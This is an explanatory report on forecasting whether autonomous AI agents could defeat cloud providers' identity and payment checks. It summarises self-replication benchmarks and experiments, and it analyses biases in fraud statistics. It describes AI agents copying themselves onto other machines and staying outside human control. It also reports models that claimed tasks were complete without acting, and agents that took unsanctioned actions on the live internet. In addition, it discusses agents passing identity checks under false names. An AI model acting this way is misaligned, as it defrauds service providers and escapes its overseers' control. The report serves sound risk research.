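# Undetected fraud and the use of fraud statistics to forecast AI agents

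## Why fraud statistics are used to forecast AI agents

Fraud statistics count the cases in which someone obtained money, goods or services by deception. Banks, police forces, courts and survey offices compile them, mostly to measure losses and decide where to direct enforcement. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence also use them to estimate whether an AI agent without a human operator could get past the identity checks and payment controls on renting a computer, because criminals face those controls every day. But the statistics include only frauds that somebody noticed and recorded, so they miss an unknown number of successful frauds and most failed attempts.

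### What an agent would have to do

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes agents as systems that complete multi-step tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Developers usually build an agent by connecting a language model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, browse websites or call other programs.

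An agent replicates autonomously when it obtains computing power, copies itself there and continues to run without human help. Researchers differ over how much of this the term requires. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as putting a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from AISI dated April 2025, is more demanding and divides replication into four parts. The agent must obtain its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), deploy itself on new systems, acquire the money or computing power to run there, and persist, which means keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods.

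An AI agent could get computing power by breaking into other people's machines or by renting it, and fraud data is relevant to renting. A cloud provider sells time on expensive hardware and often bills after the customer has used it, so it wants to know who owes the money and needs a card or account to charge. It also has reason to keep out customers who would use its machines for spam or attacks. Sign-up therefore normally requires a working payment method and some form of identity check, which the financial industry calls "know your customer" (KYC). These checks vary widely, and a small customer may only have to confirm an email address and a phone number. But payment cards are tied to banks, which in most countries must legally identify their customers. An agent that faced only a minimal check at the cloud provider might therefore still depend on someone having passed a stricter one elsewhere.

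People who write about rogue agents disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Some think that crime committed by AI would be hard to stop, but that it would be relatively easy to block the AI from spending the proceeds on computers. Others reply that blocking it would mean policing everyone who buys or rents even a single high-end server, which looks difficult. Evidence on how often real controls stop a determined impostor would help settle this, and tests of the AI systems themselves are the obvious place to look for it.

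### What the replication tests have measured

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks across its four domains. AISI's announcement gives two counts of the individual tasks, 86 and 65. AISI tested seven leading models of the time. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest variants.

Those scores use a measure called pass@10, which is easy to misread. It is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

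pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has a pass@10 of about 52%, so a model can score "above 50%" while failing more than nine times in ten. Pass@10 is a fair measure for an agent that can apply to ten unconnected providers and loses nothing when nine reject it, because it needs only one success. If the first rejection puts later applications under suspicion, the agent is in a much worse position, and this calculation no longer applies because the attempts are not independent.

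The models did best where the task had a well-defined interface. AISI found them good at navigating computing providers' websites, choosing suitably sized machines and handling cryptocurrency transactions, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the simulated identity check completely. AISI inferred that models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system unless a human helped them, though it expected later models to do substantially better on this task. The models also struggled to set up deployments robust enough to keep running, and to extract weights from behind realistic defences. Some of the failures may understate the models' abilities, because in some runs a model reported a task as complete without taking any action, or identified its surroundings as simulated and declined to continue.

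That was the position in spring 2025, but it soon changed. AISI later tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time and found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two leading models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at replicating onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI still judged the models of that period unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in sequence unnoticed.

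Experiments in 2026 combined some of those steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models a single instruction to take over a vulnerable machine and install a working AI system on it. The commercial models have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, a small open-weight model copied itself in a chain across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt.

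In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic studied whether AI models could copy themselves onto cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. In a simulated network of eight machines, it reached all eight in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

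Critics have focused on how easy the targets were. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login, as Nolan reports. Air and colleagues likewise used targets with one easy vulnerability and no layers of defence. Size is also a problem, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, according to experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. These are fair objections to any claim that such agents could spread through well-defended networks today. They are weaker objections to the trend, because Air and colleagues ran successive models against the same target and the success rate still rose steeply.

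Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Outside forecasters therefore have less reason to expect a new measurement with each model.

### What the tests leave out

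By December 2026, researchers had shown that several models could copy a working AI system onto poorly defended machines. None of these experiments measured whether an agent could rent a machine from a real provider and keep it. In the 2026 tests, the models took over machines that the researchers had supplied. Air and colleagues had obtained the four machines in the intercontinental chain from commercial cloud providers, so humans had handled any sign-up and payment the providers required before the agent started.

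RepliBench included sign-up, payment and identity tasks, but AISI used simulated versions of payment processors and cloud providers wherever it could. A simulated identity check is only as strict as its designer made it, and it lacks a fraud department, records of earlier applications and a bank that might query the payment weeks later. A forecaster can therefore learn something about the model from its pass rate, but very little about real identity checks. AISI built RepliBench to support the argument that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate. It warns that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate itself.

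Testing agents against live services would close the gap, but it could harm people who never agreed to take part. On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The challenge did not involve replication or fraud, but the accident gives AISI good reason to keep its agents away from real banks.

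### Borrowing from the human record

Forecasters use fraud data because very large numbers of human impostors have tried to get past real controls, and some of the results are on record. The standard method is to start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a group of past cases, and adjust it for what is different about the case at hand. For example, if 30 of 100 past applications under a false identity had led to an open account (an invented figure), the base rate would be 30%. A forecaster might raise that estimate for an agent that can apply thousands of times, or lower it for one that cannot appear in person.

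The group of past cases used to make a forecast is called the reference class, and choosing it is a large part of the work. An agent that tries to rent a server under a false name resembles a person who opens a bank account with a forged document, a thief who pays with a stolen card, and a front company that buys services for someone who wants to stay hidden. These groups have different success rates, and there is no statistical rule for choosing the right one.

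A selection effect is a distortion that arises because a case's features affect whether it enters the data. The replication tests contain a small example. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of its 82 runs. Air and colleagues excluded those runs and counted 12 successes in the remaining 36, a rate of 33%. Over all 82 runs, the rate is 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what the model can do when it tries, but a reader who took 33% as the share of instructions that end in a working copy would be wrong by a factor of more than two. Air and colleagues report both totals, so readers can calculate either rate. For fraud, nobody knows the total that includes undetected cases.

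Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that occur but don't appear in a given set of records. The dark figure depends on which records are used. If a bank refunds and logs a fraud but doesn't report it to the police, that fraud is part of the dark figure for police records but not for the bank's. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics*, he dealt with incomplete official records by assuming a nearly constant ratio between the crimes known to the authorities and the true total. If that assumption held, the records would understate the amount of crime but still show its trend.

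Scholars usually credit the term, which came later, to Shigema Oba, a Japanese student of criminology who used *Dunkelziffer*, or dark number, in a German book of 1908. By the 1930s at least one German writer had noticed that the hidden share depends heavily on the type of offence, and after the Second World War criminologists rejected the idea of a constant ratio between hidden and recorded crime. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) described how a long search for a measure of criminality had led to growing concern with what the statistics miss. *Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime* (De Castelbajac, 2014) traces how the metaphor caught on in England in the years before the British Crime Survey, which asks people about crimes against them whether or not they told the police. For fraud, the gap between such surveys and the recorded figures is wide.

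A forecaster who takes a success rate from fraud records is making a stronger version of Quetelet's assumption that a steady share of all crimes is recorded. The rate is accurate only if successful and failed frauds are recorded equally often, so the forecaster first needs to establish what the records leave out and whether the missing cases are mostly successes or failures. Even complete records might not measure the kind of success an agent needs. A thief can stop after one payout, but an agent that rents its computers has to keep its account open through every later check and bill.

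## How an attempted fraud becomes a statistic

Suppose a thief tries to buy something online for £132 with stolen card details. That was the average loss from this type of fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks and payment firms. For the purchase to end in a conviction, the card issuer normally has to let the payment through and the cardholder has to notice it. People in several organisations then have to report, record, investigate and prosecute it, and most cases stop before reaching a conviction.

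Published figures for England and Wales cover most of these stages. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the household survey formerly called the British Crime Survey. The ONS bulletin *Crime in England and Wales* for the year ending June 2026 gives the survey estimate and the number of reports that reached Report Fraud, the national reporting service run by the City of London Police. Some of those reports come from UK Finance and others from Cifas, a non-profit organisation whose members share records of fraud. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) gives recent totals for businesses and the courts.

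| What the series counts | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds against people in households (estimate) | 4.5 million | Year ending June 2026 | ONS |
| Frauds against UK businesses with more than one employee (estimate) | 6.04 million | 12 months before a 2024 survey | Home Office |
| UK cards and accounts that lost money to payment fraud | 4.06 million | 2025 | UK Finance |
| Reports from UK Finance to Report Fraud | About 1 million | Year ending June 2026 | ONS |
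| Reports from Cifas to Report Fraud | 405,990 | Year ending June 2026 | ONS |
| Frauds that victims reported directly to Report Fraud | 348,944 | Year ending June 2026 | ONS |
| People sentenced for fraud | 3,631 | Year ending September 2025 | Home Office |

The rows count different things, so no row is a subset of the row above it. If a thief uses two cards from one stolen wallet, UK Finance counts two cases. The owner might describe a single incident to a survey interviewer, and a court might sentence one person for that theft and fifty others.

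### Blocked or accepted

The card issuer first decides whether to approve the £132 payment, usually with software and within seconds. If it refuses, the attempt leaves almost no public record. UK Finance counts a case only when someone has lost money, so its case numbers exclude blocked attempts. The cardholder may never hear about the attempt, and the police almost certainly won't.

UK Finance publishes the value of the fraud that its members stop. In 2025 they prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, which means payments made without the account holder's permission, and failed to prevent £703.4 million. They therefore stopped about 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take. The share was the same in the first half of 2026, when members prevented £810.5 million and lost £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). In the first half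 of 2025 members prevented more, £870 million, but UK Finance again put the share at 70p in the pound.

These figures are sums of money, so the share of attempts that succeed could be far higher or lower than 30%. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank blocks one attempt to take £700 and misses three attempts to take £100 each. It has stopped 70% of the money, but three of the four attempts succeeded. If it instead blocks 70 attempts to take £10 each and misses one for £300, it has still stopped 70% of the money, but only one of the 71 attempts succeeded. In practice, too, the number of frauds can rise without a similar rise in losses, as in 2025, when card fraud cases rose by 11% while losses barely changed.

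Even a count of blocked attempts would not give the success rate per thief, because someone whose first card fails can try another. The prevented and lost amounts both omit any fraud that nobody spots, and some payments that banks refuse on suspicion may have come from genuine customers.

The rate also varies by type of payment. According to UK Finance's figures for 2025, its members stopped 96% of attempted cheque fraud by value, compared with 69% for cards and 70% for internet, telephone and mobile banking. The prevented total excludes authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending them money. This fraud accounted for £316 million of losses in the first half of 2026, nearly half of all payment fraud losses UK Finance recorded.

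A forecaster could easily pick up a much lower number by mistake. UK Finance also publishes a ratio of card fraud to card turnover, which stood at 0.057 in 2025, down from 0.084 in 2016. The table prints no unit, but a percentage fits the size of British card spending, and would mean that fraud took about 6p of every £100 spent. The same £594.9 million of card losses was about 31% of what thieves tried to take. The second figure is more than 500 times the first because the two calculations divide by different things:

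fraud per transaction = successful frauds ÷ all transactions

success per attempt = successful frauds ÷ attempted frauds

If thieves attempt 1,000 of every million card payments and 300 of theirs go through, fraud per transaction is 0.03% and success per attempt is 30%. If honest customers then start using their cards twice as often, fraud per transaction falls by about half, but thieves still succeed 30% of the time. Fraud per transaction is the right measure for a bank that wants to know what fraud costs relative to its business, but it is a poor measure of how hard the controls are to get past, because honest customers make nearly all the transactions.

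### Noticed and recognised as fraud

If the issuer accepts the £132 payment, somebody still has to spot it. That is most likely to be the cardholder, who may have only a line on a bank statement to go on. The ONS report *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* found that victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of fraud incidents in the survey for the year ending March 2025. In the same survey, 72% of people said they regularly checked the transactions on their statements, so a sizeable minority might miss a small payment.

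Other frauds take much longer to come to light. UK Finance notes that people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam. It records the loss when someone confirms the fraud, so many of the cases it logged in 2025 began much earlier. The 2025 figures also exclude frauds that were under way that year but that the victims had not yet recognised.

Criminals sometimes apply for credit under a "synthetic" identity, which is either wholly invented or a mix of real and invented details. Unlike a stolen card, a loan obtained this way has no owner with a reason to complain. When the payments stop, the lender sees a customer who has defaulted and cannot be found. An honest borrower who has lost a job and moved house can look much the same. The lender's staff must decide which kind of customer they had, and further investigation costs money they are unlikely to get back. If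 they write the loan off as bad debt, it is recorded with ordinary credit losses in the company's accounts and does not appear in any fraud series.

This loss is hard to estimate from British data. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, its commercial partners BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud-detection technology, list synthetic identities as one way criminals now pass identity checks, but they give no number. UK Finance's tables have no category for synthetic identities. The nearest is card ID theft, defined as opening or taking over a card account in someone else's name, with 103,171 cases and £54 million of losses in 2025. That definition fits a stolen identity better than an invented one. Errors also occur in the other direction, because some customers falsely claim that a thief made a purchase they made themselves.

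Even if the lender classified every default correctly, these figures would also miss accounts opened under a false name whose holders pay the bills, because UK Finance counts a case only when someone loses money. Paying would defeat the purpose for most thieves, but an AI agent that rented computers under a false name might well pay for them. It could then pass an identity check without adding a case of fraud to the statistics.

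### Reported

A cardholder who does notice the £132 will probably call the bank, because the bank can refund it. ONS estimated that 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year ending March 2025 involved a loss, and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. For bank and credit account fraud, the share fully refunded was 85%. Most losses were small, with 70% under £250. Someone who has already been refunded a small sum has little to gain from also filing a police report.

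For the year ending September 2024, ONS estimated from the survey that victims had reported one in seven frauds to the police or to Action Fraud, the service that Report Fraud later replaced. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* gives this figure. It is more trustworthy than a figure made by dividing one published total by another, because the same people describe the frauds and say whether they reported them.

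The 348,944 direct reports in the year ending June 2026 equal about 8% of the survey's 4.5 million frauds. Adding the reports from Cifas and UK Finance raises the share to 39%. Neither percentage is really a reporting rate, because some of the recorded frauds could never have appeared in the survey. The survey covers people aged 16 and over in private households, so it leaves out businesses, tourists, and residents of care homes, student halls and prisons. Report Fraud accepts reports from businesses as well as individuals, and Cifas and UK Finance report on behalf of member firms.

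That mismatch can't explain why one in 13 is lower than one in seven, because removing the businesses from the direct reports would lower the share further. A more likely reason is that the survey share includes frauds that victims reported to the police instead of to Action Fraud. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that such reports do not always reach the national service, although they should. The dates also don't quite match, since people interviewed between July 2025 and June 2026 described crimes from as far back as July 2024, while the recorded total covers a single year of reports. One in seven is the best figure for how often individual victims report a fraud, and one in 13 is closer to the share of household frauds recorded in the national system as direct reports.

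Much less is known about fraud against businesses. The Home Office cites a 2024 survey in which one in four businesses with more than one employee had experienced fraud in the previous year, with an estimated 6.04 million instances across the UK. That is more instances than the household survey found in England and Wales. But the estimate comes from a single survey, and firms could only describe frauds they had recognised. The Office for Statistics Regulation calls fraud against businesses the key gap in the data. An AI agent that deceived a company that rents out computers would be committing this kind of fraud, which official statistics measure worst.

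### Recorded

How a report is recorded depends on who sends it. Until 4 December 2025, only reports made directly to Action Fraud counted as crimes. Cifas and UK Finance sent some of their reports as information reports, which the police could use as intelligence. When Report Fraud took over from Action Fraud, Cifas began to share every report that could amount to a crime, and Report Fraud now records those that meet the Home Office's counting rules as crimes. Reports from UK Finance still count only as information.

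So the £132 purchase becomes a recorded crime if the cardholder also goes to Report Fraud, but not if the cardholder tells only the bank and the bank passes the case on through UK Finance. Most of the banks' cases probably don't even become information reports. UK Finance's members confirmed 4.06 million cases in 2025, while about 1 million reports reached the national service in the year ending June 2026. The periods differ and UK Finance covers the whole of the UK, but both differences are far too small to explain the gap.

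The number of these reports can change sharply without any change in crime. In the year ending June 2026, reports from UK Finance rose by 79%, which ONS attributes mainly to increased engagement with UK Finance members, meaning that banks were telling the police about more of the frauds they already knew of. The members' own confirmed cases rose by only 11% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 unauthorised cases, which make up more than nine in ten of the total, fell by 17%, as Business Quarter reports. Reports to the police also rose between 2022 and 2024, when UK Finance made a push to share more intelligence, and the Office for Statistics Regulation thought it unlikely that this reflected a real rise in fraud.

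*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Cifas members filed over 220,000 cases to its National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, the most for any first half of a year. Some of the increase may well reflect more fraud, but the count also depends on how many firms belong to Cifas and how diligently they file. ONS warns that changes in membership make different years hard to compare.

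Adding the three sources together can count the same fraud more than once, because a firm can belong to both Cifas and UK Finance, and a victim can also report directly. The old system did not try to remove these duplicates, according to ONS's *Improving the quality of fraud and computer misuse statistics in England and Wales* (2025). The City of London Police plan to match Cifas reports against direct ones automatically, check the matches by hand and cancel the duplicates, and then try something similar with UK Finance reports.

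The combined total also makes card and account fraud look far more dominant than it is in victims' own reports. All of UK Finance's reports and most of Cifas's fall into a single category, which covers cheques, cards and online bank accounts. By the year ending June 2026, the two organisations supplied around four-fifths of all reports. In March 2025, that category made up only about 8% of direct reports to Action Fraud.

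Official bodies are fairly open about these problems. The Office for Statistics Regulation withdrew the accreditation of police recorded crime statistics in 2014 over doubts about the data, and recorded fraud is still unaccredited. ONS stopped calling the combined series "police recorded" in October 2025 because no police officer classifies the industry reports. The police inspectorate audits how forces record other crimes, but it has never audited fraud recording and has no current plans to start.

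### Investigated and prosecuted

Report Fraud's analysts decide whether to send each report to a police force or another agency, and the force decides how much work to put in. The number of frauds referred for investigation rose by 104% in the year ending March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, but the number of outcomes that police recorded for fraud, such as a charge or a decision to close the case, rose by only 3%. Delay may explain part of the difference. Fraud cases now take more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average crime, so the charges in a given year mostly concern frauds from a year or two before.

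Prosecutors then decide whether the evidence is good enough for court. The number of fraud cases they take on has fallen by 56% since 2015, which the Home Office attributes partly to the complexity of the evidence. Over the past five years, an average of 82% of prosecutions have ended in conviction. If that rate held in the year ending September 2025, when courts sentenced 3,631 people, there were roughly 4,400 prosecutions.

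The survey estimated just over 4 million frauds against individuals in that same year, or roughly 1,100 for each person sentenced. A fraudster's chance of being caught depends on how many frauds each offender commits, which nobody knows. If each committed 100 a year, there would be about 40,000 offenders, and the courts would have sentenced the equivalent of one in 11 of them. Many offenders are also beyond the reach of British police, since more than two-thirds of cases have an international element. The ratio shows that very few individual frauds lead to a sentence, but not how long a careful fraudster could expect to keep going.

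The 82% conviction rate is even easier to misread, because it covers only cases that somebody recognised as fraud, reported and investigated, and that a prosecutor then thought strong enough to win. Court files leave out undiscovered frauds, so someone who studied only those files would conclude that fraud nearly always fails in the end. A conviction also doesn't show whether the fraud worked. In English law a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain from it, whether or not anyone hands over money, so the conviction figures include people who took thousands of pounds and people who got nothing.

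## Why recorded cases can understate or overstate success

Every attempted fraud either succeeds or fails, and a given set of records either includes it or doesn't. That makes four groups of cases, and a forecaster can see only the two in the records. The table shows all four groups for 1,000 invented attempts, 300 of which succeed.

| | In the data | Missing from the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
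| Succeeded | 100 recorded successes | 200 undetected or unreported successes | 300 |
| Failed | 350 recorded failures | 350 unrecorded failures | 700 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The missing successes include undetected successes, which nobody recognised as fraud, and frauds that a victim noticed but didn't report. An unrecorded failure is an attempt that somebody blocked or the thief abandoned, leaving no entry in the data. These records show 100 successes in 450 cases, a success rate of 22%, when the true rate is 30%.

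Missing cases can make fraud look either harder or easier than it is. Suppose 5% of the failures reach the records instead of half. The data then contain 35 failures and 100 successes, so the recorded success rate is 74%. The true rate is still 30%, because the thieves and the controls have not changed.

### The ratio of the two recording probabilities

A recording probability is the chance that a case enters the data. It can differ between successes (d_S) and failures (d_F). In the table, d_S is one third and d_F is one half. If S attempts succeed and F attempts fail, the records will contain about S × d_S successes and F × d_F failures. Dividing successes by failures gives the odds of success:

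recorded odds = (S × d_S) ÷ (F × d_F) = true odds × (d_S ÷ d_F)

The true odds in the example are 300 to 700, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 0.67, which is one third divided by one half, gives recorded odds of 0.29. Dividing 0.29 by 1.29, which is one plus the odds, converts them to a rate of 22%.

Recorded cases overstate the success rate if successful attempts are more likely than failed ones to be recorded, and understate it if they are less likely. The number of unrecorded cases (the dark figure) doesn't determine the direction of this bias. In every row below, 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed.

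| Successes recorded (d_S) | Failures recorded (d_F) | Recorded success rate | Share of attempts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50% | 22% | 55% |
| 33% | 5% | 74% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| 90% | 45% | 46% | 42% |

Records that omit 95% of attempts can still give the correct success rate if they omit the same share of successes as failures. The most complete records in the table give a rate that is off by 16 percentage points.

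Real records can leave out almost all the failures or almost all the successes. UK Finance's case numbers exclude blocked attempts, so d_F is zero and every recorded fraud is a success. A cloud provider's list of rejected applications would include the impostors the provider turned away but not those it accepted and never suspected. A forecaster who used both sources could find a success rate of 100% in one and close to zero in the other, even if the same people had made all the attempts.

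Some records include both successful and failed frauds. In the United States, people can report a fraud to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, whether or not they lost money. According to the FTC (2025), 27% of people who reported a fraud in 2023 said they had lost money. In 2024 the share was 38%, although the number of reports barely changed, at about 2.6 million. The recorded odds of success rose from 0.37 to 0.61, or by about two-thirds. Either the true odds rose by that much, or people who had lost money became more likely to report relative to those who hadn't, or both happened to some extent.

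Reports with a loss rose from roughly 700,000 to 1 million, while reports without one fell from about 1.9 million to 1.6 million. If people had lost interest in reporting near misses, that would explain the fall but not the rise, so it is probably not the only cause. Comparisons with later years will be even harder because the database keeps changing. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that 70 data sources were added during 2025, and each may have its own mix of losses and near misses.

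Even a stable share would not measure how often scam attempts succeed. Many people delete a scam message without telling anyone, so d_F is probably far below d_S, and 38% is probably much too high as a success rate per attempt. In the ONS household survey for England and Wales, the share of frauds that involved a loss was even higher, at about 71%. The two countries define and count fraud differently, so the gap is hard to interpret, but the survey shows that asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. They still have to remember an incident and think it worth mentioning, and a deleted text message is easy to forget.

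### Working back from a recorded rate

A forecaster usually knows the recorded rate and has to guess at the recording probabilities, so the formula has to run in reverse:

true odds = recorded odds × (d_F ÷ d_S)

Suppose the records show 100 successes and 350 failures, the 22% success rate from the first table. The forecaster thinks that d_S is between 0.15 and 0.45, and d_F between 0.05 and 0.5. The true rate is lowest if the records catch many successes and few failures. If d_S is 0.45 and d_F is 0.05, there were about 222 successes and 7,000 failures, a true rate of about 3%. The true rate is highest if d_S is 0.15 and d_F is 0.5, which gives about 667 successes and 700 failures, a rate of about 49%. The recorded rate of 22% is compatible with any true rate between these two.

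Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow this range. With 4.5 million records instead of 450, the forecaster would know the recorded rate very precisely but would have no better estimate of the true rate.

Knowing one recording probability exactly would narrow the range of possible true rates but still leave it wide. If d_S were known to be one third, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 30%. If instead d_F were known to be one half, the range would be 24% to 49%. Victim surveys can help estimate d_S, but d_F is harder to estimate because blocked attempts leave little public record.

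### Careful, prolific and conspicuous offenders

Both recording probabilities are averages, which can hide large differences between offenders. Suppose careful thieves made half of the 1,000 attempts and careless thieves made the other half. The careful thieves succeed more often, but only 10% of their successes enter the data, compared with 80% of the careless thieves' successes. Half of each group's failures enter the data.

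| | Attempts | Successes | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | True success rate | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful thieves | 500 | 200 | 20 | 150 | 40% | 12% |
| Careless thieves | 500 | 100 | 80 | 200 | 20% | 29% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 350 | 30% | 22% |

The totals match the first table, but the two groups' recorded success rates are now in the wrong order. Careful thieves actually succeed twice as often as careless ones, but in the records they appear to succeed less than half as often. Someone who knew about fraud only from these records would conclude that taking care lowers a thief's chance of success. If an AI agent was better than most people at avoiding attention, records like these would be a poor basis for forecasting its success, even if the forecaster had corrected the overall average.

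The offenders whom police catch may also be more active than the rest. Canela-Cacho, Blumstein and Cohen (1997), in *Relationship Between the Offending Frequency (λ) of Imprisoned and Free Offenders*, estimated λ, the number of crimes an active offender commits in a year, for robbers and burglars in three US states. Free offenders averaged one to three robberies or two to four burglaries a year, and inmates had rates 10 to 50 times higher. Because offenders varied enormously in how often they offended and only a small share were in prison at any time, the most active were overrepresented among inmates.

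If fraud follows the same pattern, prisoners' accounts will greatly overstate how many frauds a typical offender commits. They may also overstate how often fraud works, because people whose first few attempts fail have good reason to give up before they are arrested. Carelessness produces the opposite distortion, and a prison sample can contain both.

Convicted fraudsters have probably taken more than the average fraudster, because police and prosecutors have limited time and a large loss gives them more reason to act. Victims also choose which frauds to report. According to *Revisiting employee fraud*, which collected figures on investigations inside firms, employers reported to law enforcement only half of the cases in which an employee had admitted wrongdoing. If they tend to report the bigger cases, police records will exaggerate the size of a typical fraud. If an AI agent committed fraud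 to rent one server, its fraud would be more like the small ones that never reach court.

### Interviews inside and outside prison

For *Identity Theft*, Copes and Vieraitis (2007) interviewed identity thieves in US federal prisons. Their account of recruitment shows how many steps narrow such a sample. They had hoped to get a list of everyone federal prosecutors had charged with the crime, but legal problems kept the government from providing it. Instead, they searched newspapers, court decisions and prosecutors' press releases, and found 470 people sent to federal prison, 297 of whom were still there. They visited 14 prisons, interviewed 65 people and kept 59 of the interviews.

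Each of the 59 thieves had committed a fraud that someone noticed and that federal prosecutors thought worth pursuing. A newspaper, court or prosecutor's office also had to have recorded the case where the researchers could find it. The thief then had to be willing to talk and still in prison when the researchers visited, which favours people with long sentences. Copes and Vieraitis acknowledge most of this. They warn that federal convicts may have caused unusually high losses or left unusually clear evidence, and that samples of convicts may reveal more about enforcement priorities than about crime.

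Fraud had sometimes worked for these people. One estimated that she could make $2,000 in three days, and another claimed $7,000 in an hour. Many thought their skills let them offend without being punished, although 37 of the 59 had also been arrested for other crimes, most often fraud or identity theft. A conviction may come after any number of successful frauds, so one person can have cases in all four cells of the first table.

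Defenders of prison research reply that interviews with free and imprisoned offenders give largely similar results. Copes and Vieraitis cite several scholars who could find no serious contradiction between them. This is reassuring about motives and ways of thinking, but less so about success rates, which are most likely to differ because arrest separates the two groups.

A few researchers have interviewed fraudsters who were at liberty. *Towards a cybercontextual transmission model for online scamming* (Tambe Ebot, Siponen and Topalli, 2023) draws on interviews between 2014 and 2020 with 20 people in Cameroon who were still running advance fee frauds, in which the victim pays up front for something that doesn't exist. The scammers had between five and 12 years' experience. Tambe Ebot, who is Cameroonian, reached them through local recruiters because scammers are wary of strangers. They were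 free and still offending, but that doesn't mean they had never been caught.

This sample is also strongly biased toward scammers who succeeded. The recruiters presented them as people who had made money from fraud, and the scammers confirmed this in the interviews. The sample was therefore very unlikely to include anyone who had tried a few times, earned nothing and stopped. There may be many such people, because Tambe Ebot and colleagues found that a beginner could become a working scammer within hours. Anyone who treated these 20 scammers as typical would greatly overestimate a newcomer's chances of success.

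Court files from neighbouring Nigeria have the reverse bias. *Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders* draws on the records of fifty people convicted of deceiving victims through false romantic relationships, so it excludes everyone who escaped conviction. Comparing convicted scammers with free ones might show how they differ, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many scammers are in each group and how many people tried and gave up.

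### Do police catch only the incompetent?

A skilled offender who commits many crimes can be more likely to be arrested at least once than a clumsy one who commits a few. If each crime carries an independent chance *q* of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest over *n* crimes is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same calculation as for pass@10. Prison records may therefore include skilled offenders, despite the common objection that inmates are failed criminals and the skilled ones get away with it. If that objection were true, a forecaster could treat the records as a lower limit on what a competent offender can do.

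A careless thief who commits 10 frauds, each with a 5% risk of arrest, has a 40% chance of being arrested at least once. A careful thief who commits 200 frauds, each with a 1% risk, has an 87% chance. Prisons could therefore hold many skilled offenders even if the police are unlikely to catch them for any single fraud.

Whether real offenders follow this pattern depends on how far the risk per crime falls with skill. In 1979 the criminologists Blumstein and Cohen noted that it was a strong assumption to give every offender the same arrest risk per crime, because a core of professionals might offend often and seldom be arrested for any one crime. Later work found that frequent offenders do run a lower risk per crime, but they commit so many more crimes that they are still arrested more often. *Only a matter of time?* (Ouellet and Bouchard, 2016) uses estimates that Blumstein and others published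 in 2010 to calculate that people who committed assault infrequently had 0.35 to 0.66 arrests a year, while the most frequent offenders had 3.5 to 3.84. The pattern was similar for robbery and burglary.

Ouellet and Bouchard then tested the two explanations on 172 men in federal prisons near Montreal. They used a calendar to reconstruct each man's crimes, earnings and arrests, month by month, over the three years before his imprisonment. They measured competence by average earnings per crime, reasoning that someone who earns more each time has to risk arrest less often for the same income.

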